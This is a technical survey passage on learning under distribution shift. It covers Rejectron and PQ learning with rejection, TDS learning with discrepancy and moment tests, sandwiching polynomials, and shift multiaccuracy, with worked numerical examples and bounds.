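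Unfamiliar examples are hard to avoid in practice too. The detectors in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) still need them to set one constant. The paper tries to replace these examples by retraining the classifier on subsets of its own classes, and it leaves open whether any substitute built from familiar data would work.

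## Rejectron: refusing inputs with the help of unlabelled test data

Detectors trained only on examples from P have no information about where the unfamiliar inputs will be. Developers can often get this information before the classifier has to answer. A hospital, for instance, can collect a week's lung scans before deciding which to leave to the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. They prove a guarantee for every P, every Q and every hypothesis class with finite VC dimension. Before their work, no such guarantee existed even for intervals on a line.

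One example is software that filters explicit images. Spammers evade it with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. Most earlier research on adversarial inputs had considered only changes too small for people to notice.

### Few mistakes on Q and few refusals on P

A learner PQ-learns a class with tolerance ε and confidence level 1−δ if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class, with probability at least 1−δ over the two samples,

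accepted error on Q + rejection rate on P ≤ ε.

No fixed limit on refusals is possible on Q, which may consist entirely of blind spots. But as *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains, the limit on P also restricts refusals on Q, as far as the two distributions overlap:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + D,

where D is the total variation distance between P and Q. To see why, draw an input from P and replace it, with probability D, by a suitable other input. By the definition of total variation distance, there is a way to do this that makes the result a random draw from Q. The classifier can refuse the result only if it refuses the original input or if a replacement took place. The first has a probability equal to the rejection rate on P, and the second has probability D.

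This limit can be far too high. Suppose the training photographs show 100 species of mushroom equally often, and the test photographs show ten species equally often, nine familiar and one new. Each of the nine is ten times as common as in training, so D is 0.91. But a classifier that refuses nothing from P can refuse only the new species, which makes up 10% of Q. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, among inputs at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the refused inputs make up a share of Q no larger than Λ times the rejection rate on P. Here Λ is 10 for the familiar species, so a classifier that rejects 0.1% of P refuses at most 1% of Q in addition to the new species.

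### What the unlabelled inputs add

In the germination example, suppose 10,000 trials at different temperatures produced no seedlings. The unanimity rule would then refuse nearly all inputs from P. A classifier that always answers "never germinates" would be wrong every time if Q lay entirely within a narrow range of temperatures where seeds do germinate but which the trials missed.

Now suppose the developer also has a list of 10,000 temperatures to classify, and 4,000 of them fall between two neighbouring trials at 21.300 and 21.304 degrees, perhaps because a thermostat keeps a greenhouse there. No other gap contains more than 100. The classifier can refuse temperatures in the crowded gap and answer "never germinates" everywhere else. The true range contains no trial, so it lies inside a single gap, and the classifier makes at most 100 mistakes on the list, or 1%. It also refuses few inputs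 from P, because a typical gap contains only about one ten-thousandth of P.

The same reasoning gives the general trade-off between errors and rejections. If the classifier refuses every gap that contains more than a share ε of the n test inputs, it misclassifies at most a share ε of them. There are fewer than 1/ε such gaps, and each holds roughly 1/n of P, so the classifier rejects at most about 1/(εn) of P. The two limits are equal when ε is 1/√n, which is 1% for n = 10,000.

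### The algorithm

Rejectron extends this idea to any hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension. In the realizable case it works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the training data.
2. Among the rules that also fit the training data, find the rule c that disagrees with h on as many as possible of the test inputs not yet refused.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of all the test inputs, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

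The finished classifier gives h's label when h and all the rules found in step 2 agree, and refuses otherwise. Each round adds more than a fraction ε of the test inputs to those refused, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. In the germination example, h is "never germinates" and the first rule c is an interval around the 4,000 crowded temperatures. With ε = 1%, Rejectron stops after refusing those temperatures, because no remaining interval contains more than 100 test inputs.

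Rejectron uses only a few of the rules that fit the training data, chosen because they matter for the test inputs, rather than all of them as the unanimity rule does. It can therefore answer many more inputs, but it may make some mistakes.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem on an artificial dataset like the one that Kalai and Kanade later used. The dataset contains n+1 copies of each training example and one relabelled copy of each remaining test input, so contradicting a single training example adds more mistakes than all the test inputs together can. For n = 10,000, this makes about 100 million examples, although weights can replace the copies. A bigger difficulty is that finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

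### Why there are few mistakes and few refusals

Suppose Rejectron stopped while the classifier was still giving h's wrong answer on more than a share ε of the test inputs. The true rule f fits the training data and disagrees with h exactly where h is wrong. So f would have been a candidate in step 2 that disagreed with h on all of these inputs, and Rejectron would have continued. This is a contradiction, so the classifier makes mistakes on at most a share ε of the test inputs. This half of the proof uses no probability and holds for any test inputs.

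Rejectron never refuses a training example, because every rule it consults agrees with h on the whole training set. It could still refuse a large part of P that the training sample happened to miss. The proof for refusals bounds this risk by counting the possible refusal patterns. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways. The refusals depend on h and at most T = 1/ε other rules, so there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns.

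Now draw 2n inputs from P and split them at random into n training inputs and n others. If a fixed pattern refuses s of the 2n inputs, the chance that all s land outside the training half is at most 2^(−s). The chance that some pattern refuses no training input but more than a share r of the others is therefore at most

(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−rn).

Setting this equal to δ shows that r is roughly 2d·log₂(2n)/(εn). A stricter tolerance for mistakes allows more rounds and so more refusals.

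### How much data it takes

The full theorem also covers future inputs from Q. With probability at least 1−δ, the accepted error on Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on P is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

The factor of 2 allows for the difference between the test sample and Q. For intervals, which have d = 2, and δ = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Labelled examples from P, and unlabelled inputs from Q (n each) | Accepted error on Q | Rejection rate on P | Rounds |
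|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 26% | at most 13% | at most 7 |
| 100,000 | at most 9.0% | at most 4.5% | at most 22 |
| 1 million | at most 3.1% | at most 1.5% | at most 65 |
| 10 million | at most 1.0% | at most 0.5% | at most 192 |

When Q equals P, the bound of Blumer and colleagues needs about 17,000 labelled examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for intervals. The PQ bound needs far more, mainly because it shrinks like √(d/n) instead of d/n.

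Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this slower rate. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, their construction has 80,000 inputs that are equally probable under P. Q is uniform on 400 of these, two of which are positive. The training sample contains only about an eighth of the 400, so it probably includes neither positive input, and the learner cannot tell the 350 or so unseen inputs apart. If it refuses them all, it refuses about 0.44% of P, and if it labels them all negative, it is wrong on two of the 400 inputs, or 0.5% of Q. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows Q exactly. In general, the refusal rate on P and the error rate on Q are both proportional to √(d/n).

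The upper and lower bounds match only in how they scale with d and n, ignoring logarithms. At n = 10,000, Rejectron's guarantee allows losses dozens of times larger than those in this example. A second lower bound, for a fixed batch of test inputs, shows that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² training inputs and d/ε² test inputs, so a large training set cannot make up for a small test batch.

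One classifier can also cover several test distributions. The developer pools equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from P and from k test distributions and runs Rejectron on the pool. Each source makes up 1/(k+1) of the pool, so the accepted error on any one of them is at most k+1 times the accepted error on the pool. Including P ensures the classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs too.

### When some labels are wrong

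The proof that Rejectron makes few mistakes requires the true rule to fit the training data. Even a small share of wrong labels can cause many errors or refusals, as a version of another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues shows. Suppose ten rare inputs each have a probability of 1% under P. Nine are negative and one is positive, but the training data always label the positive one negative, so the labels are wrong for only 1% of P. Q is uniform on the ten rare inputs, with correct labels, and the learner cannot tell which one is positive. Refusing all ten means refusing 10% of P, while labelling them all negative means being wrong on 10% of Q.

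In general, if the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on P, no learner can guarantee that its accepted error on Q and its rejection rate on P add up to less than √(η/8). Rejectron can come within a constant factor of this if the developer knows η. It then uses fewer copies of each training example, so that c may contradict a few training labels if it disagrees with h on many more test inputs. If the best rule has an error rate of at most η on both distributions, the bounds for unlimited data are 2√(2η) + 2η for the accepted error and 4√(2η) for the rejection rate on P:

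| Error rate of the best rule (η) | No learner can guarantee a sum below | Rejectron's accepted error on Q | Rejectron's rejection rate on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | at most 30% | at most 57% |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | at most 2.9% | at most 5.7% |

An error rate of 1% would be excellent for many practical classifiers, but here it makes the guarantee nearly useless.

Purely random label errors are easier to handle in principle. If the true rule is in the class and each label is wrong independently with probability below one half, the learner can first use extra data to correct the labels. The number of extra examples grows like d·n²/δ², which is about two trillion for d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

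### An adversary who knows the model

In the definition of PQ learning, Q may not depend on the training sample. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee against an adversary who can use that sample to choose test inputs. The learner first trains h, and then n test inputs are drawn from P. The adversary may replace any number of them, knowing the training data, the true rule, h, the original test inputs and Rejectron's code. Rejectron then selects which inputs in the resulting batch to refuse.

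With probability at least 1−δ, the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the altered batch and would refuse at most a fraction ε of the genuine batch, where ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n. For d = 2 and δ = 0.01, ε is 7.6% for n = 10,000 inputs and 0.9% for a million. If the adversary replaces 3,000 of 10,000 inputs, the classifier makes at most about 760 mistakes and refuses at most about 760 of the 7,000 genuine inputs, though it may refuse all 3,000 replacements.

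The same proof covers this case, because the argument about mistakes holds for any test inputs and the argument about refusals already counts every pattern that any batch could produce. The adversary may also add correctly labelled training examples, since these can only rule out more wrong rules.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a realistic adversary would wait until the refusal rule was fixed and then choose inputs it accepts. The theorem partly answers this objection because Rejectron is deterministic, so the adversary can already work out in advance what it will refuse for any batch. But if the developer reuses the finished classifier on later inputs, an adversary who finds one accepted mistake can repeat it indefinitely. To prevent this, the developer would have to run Rejectron again on each new batch before releasing any answers.

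### A version without labels, and a test on letters

URejectron decides what to refuse without using the training labels. In each round, it looks for two rules that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many of the remaining test inputs, and refuses every input on which they disagree. The true rule and h agree on all the training inputs, so the proof that h makes few mistakes still works. URejectron has the same guarantee for a batch as Rejectron. A developer can combine it with a separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes.

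Ignoring the labels can lead to unnecessary refusals. Suppose seeds germinated at 18 and 25 degrees, with no trials in between, and many of the test inputs are at 20 degrees. Every interval that fits the labels contains 20, so Rejectron answers. But URejectron ignores the labels, so it can compare a narrow interval around 20 with an interval far from all the trials. These two rules agree on every training temperature and disagree at 20, so URejectron refuses. Its training problem is also harder, because it has to find the best pair of rules.

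Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on handwritten letters. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. On P, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) had an error rate of 3.6%, and a small neural network had one of 1.3%. Each of two test sets contained 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set were capitals of the same eight letters. For the other half of the second set, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel slightly in each.

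The simplified version runs only one round. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and refuses images that look too much like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on Q and a low rejection rate on P in both tests.

For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, which uses no test images. It refused 21% of images from P and 46% of the test set with capitals, where 0.8% of its answers were wrong. On the test set with repeated errors, it refused 24% and had a reported error rate of 77%. That rate cannot apply to the whole test set, because half the images came from P, where SelectiveNet was almost always right, so at most about half of its answers could have been wrong. It may refer to the adversary's images alone. A method that fixes its refusals before seeing the test inputs cannot detect that one of its mistakes occurs thousands of times.

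The experiment is weak evidence for the full algorithms. The same reviewer pointed out that training a classifier to separate the two samples is the obvious baseline, and that thousands of near-identical images are easy to detect. The reviewer suggested a harder test that blends different misclassified images, and kept a low score because the paper includes no run of Rejectron or the full URejectron, even on toy data.

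### Objections to the setting

The reviewer also doubted that developers would often be in the position PQ learning assumes, where they know that P is unrepresentative and have inputs from Q but don't label any of them. In one plausible case that Goldwasser and colleagues give, a company that filters messages may have public messages to train on, while its test data include private ones that nobody is allowed to read and label.

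If the developer can label inputs from Q, refusing may be the wrong response. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs have been very inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because of unbalanced training data. Goldwasser and colleagues state that developers should not use PQ learning in such cases, and should instead collect more diverse data or not use machine learning at all. The guarantee also does not prevent unequal treatment. A rejection rate of 1.5% on P is compatible with refusing everyone in a group that makes up 1.5% of P. If the same group makes up 30% of Q, the classifier may refuse 30% of people in Q. It would have classified some of them correctly, and singling people out as unusual can harm those who would prefer to remain anonymous.

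PQ learning also assumes covariate shift, and unlabelled test inputs cannot reveal whether the correct labels have changed.

The selective risk can also be high even when the accepted error is low, because the classifier may refuse most of Q. With a million examples of each kind, the accepted error for intervals is at most 3.1%. If the classifier answers only 5% of Q, more than 60% of its answers could be wrong. The developer can check for this problem without labels by dividing the bound by the share of test inputs the classifier answers.

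### Refusing inputs as they arrive

The need for a batch has led to research on learners that must answer or refuse each input immediately. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, argue that having all the test inputs in advance is often unrealistic. In their model, inputs from P arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner is not told which inputs were inserted, but it receives the correct label after each answer or refusal. All mistakes count against the learner, but refusals count only on inputs that the adversary did not insert.

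*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly optimal algorithms for this model. If P is known, the learner can measure the uncertainty among the surviving rules by the probability that they can label a few random inputs from P in every possible way. It refuses a new input if a lot of uncertainty would remain after either label. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake always reduces the uncertainty by a constant factor. For d = 2 and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and refuses at most two genuine inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

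If P is unknown but the adversary chooses the inserted inputs in advance, a learner can keep both its mistakes and its refusals of genuine inputs to the order of √(dT) over T inputs. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 of each for d = 2 and a million inputs. As a share of all inputs, the bound is √(d/T), the same rate as in PQ learning. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in general.

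*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), by a co-author of the Rejectron paper, allows arbitrary labels and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in the class. For halfspaces, the learner can limit its excess mistakes and its refusals of genuine inputs to about T^(2/3) each over T inputs, ignoring logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. For a million inputs, that is 10,000, or 1%. The √η barrier does not apply because the learner also sees labels, correct or not, for the inserted inputs, whereas Rejectron never sees a label from Q. A system that rarely learns whether its answers were right cannot use these methods.

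### Stopping in the middle of a task

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in a training environment. Its recordings from the test environment, such as dashcam videos without the driver's steering commands, show only the situations the expert encountered. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently.

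They tested an approximate version that hands control to the expert when it stops. The results show how much of the gap in performance between the learned policy and the expert it closed in the test environment:

| Task | Change in the test environment | Share of the gap closed | Training-environment episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
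| Freeway (Atari game) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari game) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing carefully which policies to consult mattered only for the pendulum. There, when both methods could hand over in 5% of training episodes, a random choice left 27% of the gap and SeqRejectron left 0.2%. In the other tasks, simpler methods did about as well. The unlabelled recordings mattered more. For the walker, policies trained to disagree with the main one on these recordings closed 51% of the gap, while policies trained without them closed 16%.

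SeqRejectron shares Rejectron's main weakness, which is that it limits refusals only in the training environment. After a large change, the system may stop in nearly every episode. Finishing those episodes also requires an expert who can take over at any moment.

### Slightly altered images

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines batches of test inputs with refusal against a weaker adversary, who can change each pixel of an image only slightly. Its method, TLDR, trains a neural network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images together, so that small changes to either kind do not affect the network's answers. TLDR then refuses any image for which an even smaller change would alter the answer.

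Suppose the adversary can move an image by at most r, and the classifier gives the correct label everywhere within r/3 of the point one third of the way from the original image to the altered one. If the classifier's label changes anywhere within r/3 of the altered image, it refuses. Otherwise its label is correct, because the region around the altered image touches the region around the intermediate point. The resulting error bound shrinks like d/n instead of √(d/n). But the learner isn't given the intermediate point, so it has to look for a rule that works for every possible one, and such a rule may not exist.

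They tested several methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10 photographs, using the strongest attack they had for each. An altered image counts as a success if the classifier refuses it or labels it correctly, while an unaltered image must be labelled correctly:

| Method | Uses the test batch | Can refuse | Success rate, MNIST | Success rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered images | No | No | 89.7% | 44.8% |
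| The same, with refusal | No | Yes | 96.8% | 63.4% |
| TADV, an earlier batch method | Yes | No | 94.3% | 54.1% |
| URejectron | Yes | Yes | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | Yes | Yes | 97.2% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the best setting for URejectron refused nothing, and with other settings the success rate was close to zero. This does not contradict its guarantee. With 10,000 examples, the bound for a batch is below 100% only if the VC dimension is less than about 350, and neural networks for photographs have a far higher VC dimension.

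Most of TLDR's advantage came from refusal. Without it, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.6%. When Palumbo and colleagues kept refusal but left the unlabelled batch of test images out of training, the rate fell only to 72.5% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on MNIST. The batch, which is essential in the theory of PQ learning, made little difference against an adversary limited to small changes.

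## Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Rejectron decides separately for each input whether to refuse it, which requires solving a training problem that has no known fast algorithm even for simple classes of classifiers. Making a single decision about the whole test set can be easier. Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier that a company trained on scans from elsewhere. The hospital collects a week's unlabelled scans, and a test either certifies the classifier for such scans or rejects them all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this TDS learning. They mention studies in which models for detecting skin cancer and pneumonia generalized poorly, often because the data had changed.

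### An older bound with three terms

Research on domain adaptation, which studies how to use a model on inputs from a new source, provides a bound that involves no refusals. For a classifier h and a hypothesis class,

error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + λ + discrepancy.

Here λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single rule in the class achieves. The discrepancy is the rate at which h and f disagree on inputs from Q minus the rate at which they disagree on inputs from P, maximized over all rules f in the class.

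To prove the bound, let f* be the rule that achieves λ. When h is wrong on an input from Q, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on Q is at most their disagreement rate on P plus the discrepancy. On P they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the error of h plus the error of f*. The errors of f* on P and Q add up to λ, so the error of h on Q is at most its error on P plus the discrepancy plus λ.

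In the cable example, the training data show that the breaking load is between 700 and 760 kilograms. Suppose h uses a threshold of 730 and P is uniform from 0 to 1,000 kilograms, so the error of h on P is at most 3%. Half of the loads in Q come from P, and the other half are uniform between 700 and 760. A rule with a threshold of 760 disagrees with h on 3% of P but on 26.5% of Q, so the discrepancy is 23.5 percentage points. The true rule is in the class, so λ is zero and the bound is 26.5%, which is the error rate h would have on Q if the true threshold were at either end of the range.

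A developer can estimate the error on P from labelled examples. The discrepancy doesn't depend on the correct labels, so unlabelled inputs from P and Q are enough to estimate it. But λ includes errors on Q, and measuring those requires labels from Q. λ is zero if the class contains a rule that is always right on both distributions. Otherwise it can be large even under covariate shift. For example, suppose all the germination trials were at 25 degrees or below, half of Q is at 90 degrees, and the class contains only rules of the form "germinates above t". A threshold that fits the trials is wrong on half of Q, and one that is right at 90 degrees is wrong about every seed that germinated.

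The discrepancy can be measured, but it is hard to compute because a program has to search through all the rules in the class. Known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that the most common version, which compares every pair of rules, is computationally hard in general.

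### What the learner has to guarantee

A TDS learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. In the realizable case, it has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: for every Q, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner either rejects or outputs a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1−δ.

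A learner that always rejects is sound, so the definition also needs completeness. If Q differs from P, the learner may reject, or it may accept if the shift is harmless. After acceptance, the classifier answers every input, so its selective risk equals its accepted error. In PQ learning, selective risk can be high even when accepted error is low. The confidence level does not apply to the accepted cases alone, as with CIC, the method for setting language models' refusal thresholds.

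Testing whether Q equals P is infeasible when inputs have many features. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) explains that testing whether n yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. For continuous measurements, no finite number of samples is enough. A TDS learner only needs to detect differences that could make its classifier inaccurate.

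### Counting the doubtful inputs

Klivans and colleagues give a fast algorithm for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. It assumes that P is a standard Gaussian in k dimensions, which means that an input consists of k independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A vector v of length 1, at right angles to the boundary, describes the halfspace. The label of an input x is the sign of v·x, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The algorithm has three steps:

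1. Find a vector u whose halfspace fits the training data. With enough data, the true vector is within a distance b = ε^(3/2)/(10√k) of u.
2. For each test input, check whether two vectors within b of u would give it different labels. If so, the input is doubtful.
3. Reject if more than a share 3ε/4 of the test inputs are doubtful. Otherwise accept, and output the halfspace given by u.

The first step relies on P being Gaussian, because the share of inputs on which two halfspaces disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by π. A halfspace with a low error rate must therefore have almost the right direction.

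The true vector is within b of u, so u gives the correct label for every input that is not doubtful. If the test set is accepted, u can be wrong on at most a fraction 3ε/4 of the test inputs. Soundness follows because the remaining ε/4 allows for the difference between the test sample and Q.

Completeness requires that few inputs from P are doubtful. Changing u by at most b changes u·x by at most b times the length of x, so x can be doubtful only if |u·x| is no larger than this bound. The average squared length under P is k, so at most a share ε/4 of inputs are longer than √(4k/ε). For the others, b times the length is at most ε/5, so they can be doubtful only if u·x is between −ε/5 and ε/5. Since u·x follows a bell curve, it falls in this range with probability at most 0.16ε. In total, the doubtful share of inputs from P is below ε/2, and in a large enough test sample it will stay below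 3ε/4.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs (k/ε)^(3/2) labelled examples and k/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled ones. For k = 10 measurements and ε = 1%, that is about 32,000 labelled and 11,000 unlabelled examples. Ordinary learning needs on the order of 1,000 labelled examples.

The algorithm accepts some very large shifts. For example, in ten dimensions, multiplying every measurement by ten gives a Q that hardly overlaps with P, yet it moves no input into or out of the doubtful region, a thin wedge around the boundary that widens with distance from the origin. But when ε is 1%, the algorithm will usually reject a Q with 2% of its inputs in the wedge, even if u happens to classify them all correctly.

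### When the training data show only one label

This method can fail if the boundary does not have to pass through the origin. Suppose inputs have 100 measurements and the boundary is ten standard deviations from the origin. The training examples will almost certainly all have the same label, so they contain almost no information about the boundary's direction. Every input at least ten standard deviations from the origin is then doubtful, because some halfspace that fits the data would give it the other label. These inputs make up nearly half of P, so the learner would reject even if Q equalled P.

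In this case the learner can give every input the common label, which is wrong only for inputs beyond the boundary. To bound the share of these inputs in Q, it checks the moments of the test data, which are the averages of single measurements, of products of two measurements, and so on. For any direction v, the average of (v·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of moments of order four, and under P it equals 3. For an input ten or more standard deviations out in the direction v, (v·x)⁴ is at least 10,000. If the moments of the test data match those of P, such inputs make up at most about 0.03% of the test data. This bound holds for every direction, so the learner does not need to know where the boundary is.

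Klivans and colleagues' algorithm for general halfspaces combines the two methods. If both labels are common enough in the training data, it first estimates the direction of the boundary by averaging the training inputs after reversing the sign of those labelled negative. Under a Gaussian P, the components parallel to the boundary cancel out. It then estimates the boundary's position and counts the doubtful test inputs. If one label is too rare, it checks moments up to an order proportional to log(1/ε).

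### Sandwiching polynomials

Checking moments also works for richer classes, such as intersections of several halfspaces. The learner compares all moments up to order 2ℓ with their values under P and rejects if any differs by more than a small amount. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree ℓ to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, by minimizing the average squared error. The classifier labels each input with the sign of p.

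The squared difference between two polynomials of degree ℓ is a polynomial of degree at most 2ℓ, so its average is a weighted sum of the moments that the learner has checked. Two polynomials that are close on average under P are therefore also close under Q. But the true rule f jumps between −1 and +1, so it is not a polynomial. A polynomial could be close to f under P and far from it on inputs that are rare in P and common in Q.

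Sandwiching polynomials fill this gap in the proof. They are a pair of degree-ℓ polynomials, one never above f and the other never below it. If the two are close under P, matching moments ensure that they are also close under Q. Since f lies between them at every input, f is close to the lower one under Q. The fitted polynomial p is close to the lower one under P, and therefore under Q, so p is close to f under Q. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of (p − f)². The learner never has to find the sandwiching pair, because the proof only requires that it exists.

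Suppose an input is a single measurement x, and f is +1 when x is at least 10 and −1 otherwise. The constant −1 is never above f, and the polynomial −1 + 2(x/10)⁴ is never below f, because the added term is at least 2 when x is at least 10. If x follows a standard Gaussian, the average squared difference between these two bounds is about four in a million. The argument about distant boundaries uses essentially the same pair of bounds.

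The polynomials are harder to construct when f jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a general construction. In one dimension, it starts the upper polynomial by replacing the jump with a steep ramp that rises from −1 to +1 between −w and 0. The ramp is never below f and differs from it only on that interval, which has a probability of at most 0.4w. The construction then approximates the ramp with a polynomial between −R and R, and raises this polynomial slightly to keep it above the ramp. Outside that range the polynomial might fall below f, so the construction adds a second one that is tiny near the centre and outgrows the first further out. Gaussian inputs are so rare there that the addition hardly changes the average. A ramp between 0 and w gives the lower polynomial in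 the same way.

A smaller tolerance requires a steeper ramp and a higher degree. For halfspaces, the degree grows like 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. At ε = 10%, 1/ε² is 100, and ten measurements have about 47 trillion moments up to order 100. The result shows how the required work grows but does not give a practical test.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a test that depends on the trained classifier. It compares averages of products of measurements, each multiplied by the classifier's label for the input. If these averages match, the discrepancy for that classifier is small. The sandwiching polynomials need only be close in absolute difference, which is a weaker condition than being close in squared difference. Training and testing are also separate, so the hospital could run the test itself if it had the company's classifier and unlabelled inputs from P.

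Some classes are much harder for TDS learning than for ordinary learning. If the positive inputs form a convex region and P is Gaussian, Klivans and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least 2^(0.04k) examples from P or from Q when k is large. For ordinary learning, the exponent grows only like √k. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian inputs lie close to the surface of a sphere, and a convex region can contain almost any selection of them while leaving out the rest. The learner can therefore infer little about the labels of particular test inputs from the labels of the training examples.

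### When no rule is always right

In the agnostic case, the guarantee has to depend on λ. Suppose the inputs in Q are distributed as in P, but the labels are either the same as in P or all reversed. The learner's data look the same in both cases, so by completeness it has to accept in both. Its classifier has to be accurate if the labels are unchanged, so it is almost always wrong if they are reversed. In the reversed case, λ is 1 because every classifier's error rates on P and Q add up to 1.

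The moment-matching algorithm guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε on Q. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of both distributions, λ is 2% and the bound is 64%. Later work reduced this to

error on Q ≤ λ + opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on P. If nothing changes between P and Q, λ equals 2·opt and the bound is 3·opt + ε. An ordinary agnostic learner achieves opt + ε, so merely allowing for a possible shift triples the permitted error.

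Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the separate opt term. In the proof of the older bound, h and f* disagree on P at most as often as the error of h plus the error of f*, and opt comes from the error of h. Stavropoulos instead requires a classifier with low shift multiaccuracy error, which is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of

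(how often h and f disagree on Q) − (error of f on P).

This quantity depends only on labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. If it is at most ε, then the rate at which h disagrees with f* on Q is at most the error of f* on P plus ε. Adding the error of f* on Q bounds the error of h on Q by λ + ε, where λ is the sum of the errors of f* on P and Q.

To find such a classifier, the learner first makes the same quantity small with P in place of Q. A known method from research on algorithmic fairness does this by repeatedly calling an ordinary agnostic learner. The resulting classifier is called multiaccurate, and its answers may be partly random. Switching from P to Q increases the quantity by at most the discrepancy, which the learner can limit with the test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

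The following table leaves out ε and assumes that the same rule is best on P and on Q:

| Guarantee | Best rule wrong on 1% of P and Q | Best rule wrong on 5% of P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 32λ | 64% | No useful limit |
| λ + opt | 3% | 15% |
| λ (shift multiaccuracy) | 2% | 10% |
| Ordinary agnostic learning, if Q equals P | 1% | 5% |

The new bound is still twice the best error when the distribution doesn't change between training and testing. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and h outputs the best rule's label but flips it at random 5% of the time. Then h disagrees with every rule exactly as often as the labels do, so it is perfectly multiaccurate, but it is wrong on 9.5% of inputs. However, another recent result shows that any efficient method for finding multiaccurate classifiers can be turned into an efficient ordinary agnostic learner, whose error exceeds opt by only on the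 order of √ε. In this sense the new definition fully includes agnostic learning, which no earlier version of TDS learning was known to do.

It also means that known limits on agnostic learning now apply to TDS learning. For halfspaces and a Gaussian P, every algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages needs time that grows at least like k^(c/ε), for some constant c. The best earlier lower bound had an exponent of order log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the exponent rises from about 5 to 100. The older definition left more room for fast algorithms because it allows three times the best error, and when Q equals P, a fast algorithm can come within 1% of the best error, plus ε.

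### Testing for differences that the rules can detect

Shift multiaccuracy is closely related to a limited test of whether P and Q are the same. Bun and colleagues study a test that must accept if Q equals P and reject if some rule in a given class labels noticeably more inputs positive under one distribution than under the other. For example, a researcher might ask whether any small decision tree picks out a group more common among patients with a disease than in the general population. The test needs at most on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the difference to be detected. For halfspaces in ten dimensions and a difference of 1%, that is about 110,000 samples, ignoring constants.

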